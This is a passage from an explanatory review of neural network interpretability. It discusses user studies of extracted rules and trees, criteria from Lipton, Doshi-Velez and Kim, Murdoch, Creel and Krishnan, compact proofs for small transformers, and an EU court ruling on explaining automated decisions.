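| Correct predictions, income | 77.1% | 87.5% | 91.9% |
| Correct predictions, house prices | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Correct predictions, heart disease | 74.4% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| Model's accuracy on its original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |

The comparison between the groups is unfair to the readers, so the difference is less impressive than it looks. Chen and colleagues gave everyone a guideline rule for each subject and deliberately trained the read-only model on data that did not fit the rule. The editors were predicting the behavior of a model they had shaped themselves. As one of them said, "I know the rule well because I created it." Editing also made the models less accurate on the original data, although help from the system recovered about half of the loss and cut the average editing time from 7.2 to 3.4 minutes.

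The results within the read-only group are more informative. Participants predicted each answer first without the tree and then with it. Seeing the tree raised their score from 66.6% to 77.1% for income and from 60.5% to 74.4% for heart disease, but only from 61.6% to 61.9% for house prices. On average, the trees agreed with their networks on about 97% of cases, so anyone who followed the branches should have scored much higher. Some participants may have trusted their own expectations instead. One complained that a branch with more bedrooms led to a low price "when logically it should be high".

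In a preliminary study with 14 people, most participants preferred rules that matched their own reasoning over more accurate guideline rules. Someone who rejects a rule as implausible may also predict the model's behavior badly, even when the rule describes the model correctly. This is a problem for anyone extracting rules from a network, because the network may have learned something that seems implausible.

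### From small models to exact equivalents

Most exact rule-based equivalents of neural networks are much larger than the models participants read in these studies. Lage and colleagues used at most ten lines of rules, and *Visualizing Rule Sets* says, without giving measurements, that longer lists can be surprisingly daunting. Chen and colleagues limited their trees to four levels and 16 leaves, or at most 31 nodes, while the exact tree for even the small iris network has 114 nodes.

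Each node of an exact tree also takes more work. A test in the iris tree requires four multiplications, four additions and a comparison. A path with one test for each of the network's 12 hidden neurons therefore takes 108 operations, not counting the formula at the leaf. This is above the number at which Slack and colleagues suspect people struggle, and their method of counting would give an even higher total.

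Length is less of a problem for i-or rules, since a small network like the one for diabetes needs only a few of them. But none of the experiments described here used fuzzy rules, and people may well find them hard to understand. A reader has to combine degrees of truth, not just check whether conditions hold, and nobody knows the i-or connective from everyday language. Up to 44% of people fail a quiz that tests their understanding of "and", and i-or is unlikely to be easier.

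Specialists might do better than the online workers and students in most of these studies, since they know what the inputs mean. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an experiment in which 100 students found larger models easier to understand when the subject was familiar and harder when it was not. The breast tumour network would suit a direct test. Researchers could give some pathologists its fuzzy rules and others its table of weights, then compare how well each group predicts the network's output for new patients.

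## What should decide whether a network counts as interpretable?

Researchers and philosophers have proposed several criteria for interpretability, and a rule-based model can meet one and fail another. An experiment with pathologists could show whether fuzzy rules help people predict a network's output, but not whether prediction is the right criterion.

We can compare them on the lender who approves anyone with at least two of three things: a job, savings and a guarantor. Suppose the lender uses a network with one hidden neuron, ReLU(s − 1), where s is the number of conditions an applicant meets, and approves if the neuron's output is above 0.5. The output is 0 when s is 0 or 1, 1 when s is 2, and 2 when s is 3. This network has at least three exact equivalents:

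- the rule "approve if at least two of the three conditions hold"
- a decision tree with five tests, each on one condition
- the rule "if the neuron's output is above 0.5, approve; otherwise refuse"

All three give the same decision as the network for all eight possible applicants, so a criterion can distinguish them only by something other than their outputs.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

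Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers often declare models interpretable without saying what they mean, and distinguished three kinds of transparency:

- **Simulatability:** a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
- **Decomposability:** every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
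- **Algorithmic transparency:** we understand the learning algorithm, for instance because we can prove that training always reaches the same solution.

The rule "at least two of three" is simulatable and decomposable, and so is the lender's network, since s − 1 is the number of conditions beyond the first. The rule about the neuron's output is also easy to apply, but only because this network is tiny.

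Translating a trained network into rules cannot provide algorithmic transparency. The rules describe only that network, and ordinary training does not guarantee that a second run would produce the same one.

Lipton adds that simulatability may refer either to the size of the whole model or to the calculation for a single input. The distinction matters for trees because each input follows only one path. The exact tree for the forest-cover network has 7.6 million nodes, while the network has roughly 6,000 weights and biases. This fits Lipton's conclusion that no type of model is intrinsically interpretable, and that unwieldy rule lists and deep trees can be less transparent than compact networks.

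Decomposability can also mislead. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. The term "vaccinated" is clear, but a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion from its weight.

### Judging by use

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand. They argue that people need it when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system. A lender, for example, may want fair decisions but be unable to list every form of unfairness in advance. A program that sorts letters by postal code needs no explanation, because mistakes do little harm and people have tested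 the task thoroughly.

They describe three ways to evaluate interpretability. The most direct is to give the system to the people who will use it, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measure whether they do the job better. A good baseline is how much an explanation written by another person would help them. An easier option is to give ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output or saying what would change it. The easiest is to use a proxy, such as the depth of a tree, without involving people. They consider proxies most appropriate once experiments have shown that the type of model is interpretable.

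By this standard, most of the evidence for rule extraction is weak. Counts of rules, conditions and nodes are proxies for interpretability, and the experiments that might justify using them tested short crisp rules and small trees, not i-or rules or exact trees with oblique tests. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend that the evaluation match the claim, so a proof that fuzzy rules are equivalent to a network is not evidence that doctors can understand the rules.

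The best format may also depend on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that someone making a decision at a bedside needs an explanation they can understand quickly, while a scientist may have days to study one.

Success in a real task is strong evidence that an explanation is useful, but weaker evidence that anyone understands the model. If a network is more accurate than the doctors who use it, even a false explanation will improve their diagnoses if it persuades them to follow the network. Lipton warns that designers risk this when they optimize explanations to satisfy people's subjective demands. A fair test should therefore include cases that the network gets wrong, as the experiment did with three-bathroom apartments that the model overpriced.

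### Accuracy and relevance

In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) propose three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the world. Descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a problem they have chosen.

One of their examples, a list of seven rules that predicts the risk of a stroke within a year, does well on all three. The rules were learned from the records of 12,586 patients with an irregular heartbeat. The first gives a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 who are paralysed on one side of the body. The list is about as accurate as competing models, and patients and carers can follow it.

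An exact equivalent has the same predictive accuracy as its network. Judged by its outputs, it also has perfect descriptive accuracy, but so does the original table of weights. Of the three criteria, an exact translation can therefore improve only relevance. In the lender's case, an applicant wants to know what to change, while a regulator wants to know whether the lender treats groups equally. The applicant can see what to change directly from the rule "at least two of three", but the regulator also needs data on who has savings and guarantors.

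Another of their examples shows why the form of a model matters. Researchers trained a model on 14,199 pneumonia patients to predict who would die, and it associated asthma with a lower risk. The pattern was real, but only because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have endangered those patients. The researchers noticed the problem because the model had a separate term for each feature, so they could inspect the effect of asthma by itself. In an i-or rule base, that effect would be spread over many rules, and a doctor could read them all and still miss the problem.

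Murdoch and colleagues also advise against interpreting parts of a model that change after small changes to the data or the model. The thresholds in i-or rules can change even when the network does not, because they depend on where the translator puts the bias.

### The algorithm, the code and the run

The philosopher Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, starts from a different problem, that of scientists who depend on programs too complex to check. Creel distinguishes three things they might know:

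- **Functional transparency** is knowing which algorithm the program carries out.
- **Structural transparency** is knowing how the code carries it out.
- **Run transparency** is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and the data.

Each can exist without the others. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. On balloon-borne telescopes, cosmic rays can corrupt stored data, which nobody could discover by reading the code.

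Creel thinks the main gap in our understanding of all but the smallest neural networks is functional, meaning that we don't know how the parts work together. Someone with the weights can trace an image through every neuron and still not know why the network classified it correctly or how much each neuron contributed. For this reason, Creel finds Lipton's simulatability too weak if it means following the calculation for one input, since a program might have one easy path and thousands of hard ones. Following every path would be better, but Creel thinks it still relies on adding up individual cases and doesn't provide the functional knowledge people need.

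This objection applies to exact trees, which are lists of paths. Even with the lender's five-test tree, a reader has to compare several branches to see that it counts conditions, which is explicit in the rule "at least two of three". Like that rule, the three-line program for finding the most frequent character is functionally transparent.

A rule set alone cannot provide run transparency. If the lender's computer records a blank answer about a guarantor as "no", it will refuse some people who qualify, even though the network and the rules both work correctly.

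Rounding can break even an exact equivalence. Suppose a sigmoid neuron has two weighted inputs, 40 and −40. They sum to 0, so the neuron outputs 0.5. In the equivalent i-or rule, the first input has a degree of truth so close to 1 that ordinary 64-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. The i-or formula then gives 1 for any second degree above 0. The theorem of Benítez and colleagues still holds for real numbers, but a program that applies the formula directly would give the wrong answer.

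### Compact proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) suggests a criterion that needs no human judges. An explanation is better if it leads to a shorter proof that the network performs well, and if the accuracy the proof guarantees is close to the network's actual accuracy.

The lender's rule shows how an explanation can shorten a proof. Suppose a larger version of the rule approves anyone who meets at least 15 of 30 conditions, and a network approves when a weighted sum of the conditions is above 14.5. Checking the network against the rule on every combination of conditions would take more than a billion runs. But if every weight is exactly 1, the sum is the number of conditions met, so we only need to check that the network refuses at 14 and approves at 15.

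Gross and colleagues tested the idea on 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP. The models read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average they were right for 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences.

The researchers first worked out how the models do this. The attention head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1 in its value, then copies what it attends to. In the sequence 3, 17, 40, 42, for example, 42 receives about 12 times as much attention as 40, so the model outputs 42. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

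They then wrote 102 kinds of proof that rely on this explanation to different extents. Each proof is mostly a long calculation, so they measured its length by the number of arithmetic operations. Wherever a proof does not use a fact about the model, it has to assume the worst case. The table shows four kinds of proof, with results averaged over the 151 models.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
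|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Split the model into its separate paths, and check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Also use the fact that attention depends mainly on a number's size | 34.9% | about 2 million |
| Also use the fact that some components barely vary | 70.2% | about 2 million |

A low guarantee means that the proof leaves too much unexplained, not that the model is inaccurate. The last two rows give the clearest evidence that understanding helps, since one more fact about the model doubled the guarantee with about the same amount of computation. Gross and colleagues also found that, for proofs of the same length, the guarantee tended to be tighter for models whose attention fitted the simple description more closely.

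The main obstacle is that small unexplained errors add up. If the weights in the lender's larger network lie between 0.9 and 1.1 instead of being exactly 1, someone who meets 14 conditions could score up to 15.4 and wrongly get a loan. A proof that uses only this range can guarantee the right decision for people who meet at most 13 conditions or at least 17, which is 58% of all combinations. The network might still be right nearly every time, because weights that are too high and too low tend to cancel out. In the transformers, assuming the worst about several approximations at once made some guarantees worthless, and deeper networks would have more errors to combine.

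This criterion separates exact equivalents that the other criteria have trouble ranking. The rule that merely refers to the neuron's output does not shorten a proof. An exact tree with a leaf for every activation pattern may save little over checking the patterns one by one. A rule such as "count the conditions" saves a great deal, though the work of proving that the network follows the rule must be included.

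A shorter proof does not guarantee that a person understands the network, since a computer could find a shortcut that makes no sense to people. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs usually left fewer facts about the model unexplained, but they studied only one simple task and acknowledge that the proofs produced no qualitatively new insights. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) still recommends compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of how networks work, because they reward both accuracy and simplicity. It cites two later papers on the method.

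### What an applicant is entitled to know

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in automated decisions about them. In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues reported that legal scholars disagreed about how far this right went.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice clarified what companies must explain about automated decisions, in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step of the process in detail does not meet this duty, because neither is a concise and intelligible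 explanation. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the outcome. If the company considers some of the information a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the competing interests.

Most exact equivalents would fail this test. A fuzzy rule base with a condition for every input is a complex formula written in words, and a tree with thousands of nodes describes every step in detail. The rule "at least two of three" would probably pass. A single sentence to an applicant who has only a job might also pass: "We would have approved you if you had savings or a guarantor."

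The lender can write that sentence without an interpretable model, by changing the applicant's data, running the network again and reporting what happens. This is easy with three inputs, but finding the smallest change can be very hard for large networks. The ruling also seems to count against relying on surrogates, because a surrogate may not describe the procedure the company actually applied.

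### Is interpretability the wrong goal?

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that a criterion is worth searching for. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), she argues that the word "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical definition captures it.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) adopts Lipton's three kinds of transparency, but calls a model algorithmically transparent if its mathematical process from input to output can be inspected. Any network with published weights meets this definition, whereas Lipton wrote that modern deep learning lacks algorithmic transparency.

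Krishnan's second argument is that people usually want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and that there may be better ways to achieve those goals. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination can compare approval rates between groups without understanding the network. Knowing how a network reached a decision also may not justify the decision. In a passage quoted by Pedeferri (2021), Krishnan compares this to asking someone why they gave an answer and being told how their neurons fired.

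Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, find her point about other solutions compelling, but argue that it is no reason to stop defining the term. They propose that interpreting means turning one explanation into another that is easier to understand. A network's weights and inputs already explain its output in one sense, because the output follows from them. Adding neurons makes this explanation harder for people to understand, but it is still an explanation.

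This definition suits rule extraction well. Even an exact translation into rules counts as interpretation only if the rules are easier to understand than the weights.

Krishnan's argument also faces a practical objection, because tests can find only the problems that someone has thought to test for, while people who read a model may find others. For example, a reader could notice in a readable model that asthma lowers the predicted risk without having suspected it beforehand. Doshi-Velez and Kim make a similar point about biases that designers did not consider in advance. Krishnan's argument is therefore strongest for well-defined goals, such as equal approval rates, and weakest for unknown errors. She says that her paper "does not make a decisive case for the abandonment of the concepts".

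### Who has to understand the model?

Researchers disagree partly about what interpretability is a property of. Zerilli (2022) treats it as a property of explanations rather than systems. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, observes that people use "opacity" both for a feature of AI systems and for the situation of people trying to understand them. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, considers opacity in medical models a problem only insofar as it hinders particular purposes, such as helping clinicians and machines make good decisions together. *Emergent, not Immanent* (2026) goes furthest, arguing that interpretations emerge from the model, the people, the context and the interpretive method together.

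Whether a model is interpretable depends partly on the reader. A pathologist can judge a condition about cell clumps that means nothing to a software engineer. But no human can read a tree with 7.6 million nodes. Lipton makes a similar point about simulatability. What counts as a reasonable time is subjective, but human abilities are limited enough to keep the ambiguity within a few orders of magnitude. We can therefore call some models unreadable without naming an audience, but a claim that a model is interpretable should state for whom and for what purpose.

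### A matter of degree?

Most of the criteria allow for degrees, such as how quickly people can work with a model or how long a proof is. Ordyniak and colleagues write that a model "is not just interpretable or not", because different models make different questions easy to answer.

However, even if interpretability is a matter of degree, it may be impossible to say which of two models is more interpretable overall when every individual comparison is clear. Compact proofs are scored on length and tightness, and one explanation may be better on the first and worse on the second. In the complexity results, decision trees do better than linear models on one question and worse on another.

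The law requires a yes-or-no answer on whether a company has given an applicant enough information. A court can set a threshold for a particular purpose, but the same threshold may not suit a scientist or an engineer.

### When matching outputs is enough

A network and its exact translation into rules produce the same outputs. If the translation is more interpretable than the network, the reason must be something other than its outputs, such as the length of the rules or the terms they use.

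But once a reader can understand the rules, it is very useful that their outputs match the network's, because anything the reader establishes about the rules' decisions is also true of the network's. For example, if the rule "at least two of three" is exactly equivalent to the lender's network, the network never refuses anyone with a job and savings. This holds even if the network reaches its decisions in a different way.

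Questions about what happens inside the network, such as which neuron an engineer should change to correct a mistake, require causal correspondence as well as the match. Gross and colleagues' method falls in between, because it proves something about outputs, but a proof is usually short only if it follows the network's actual mechanism.
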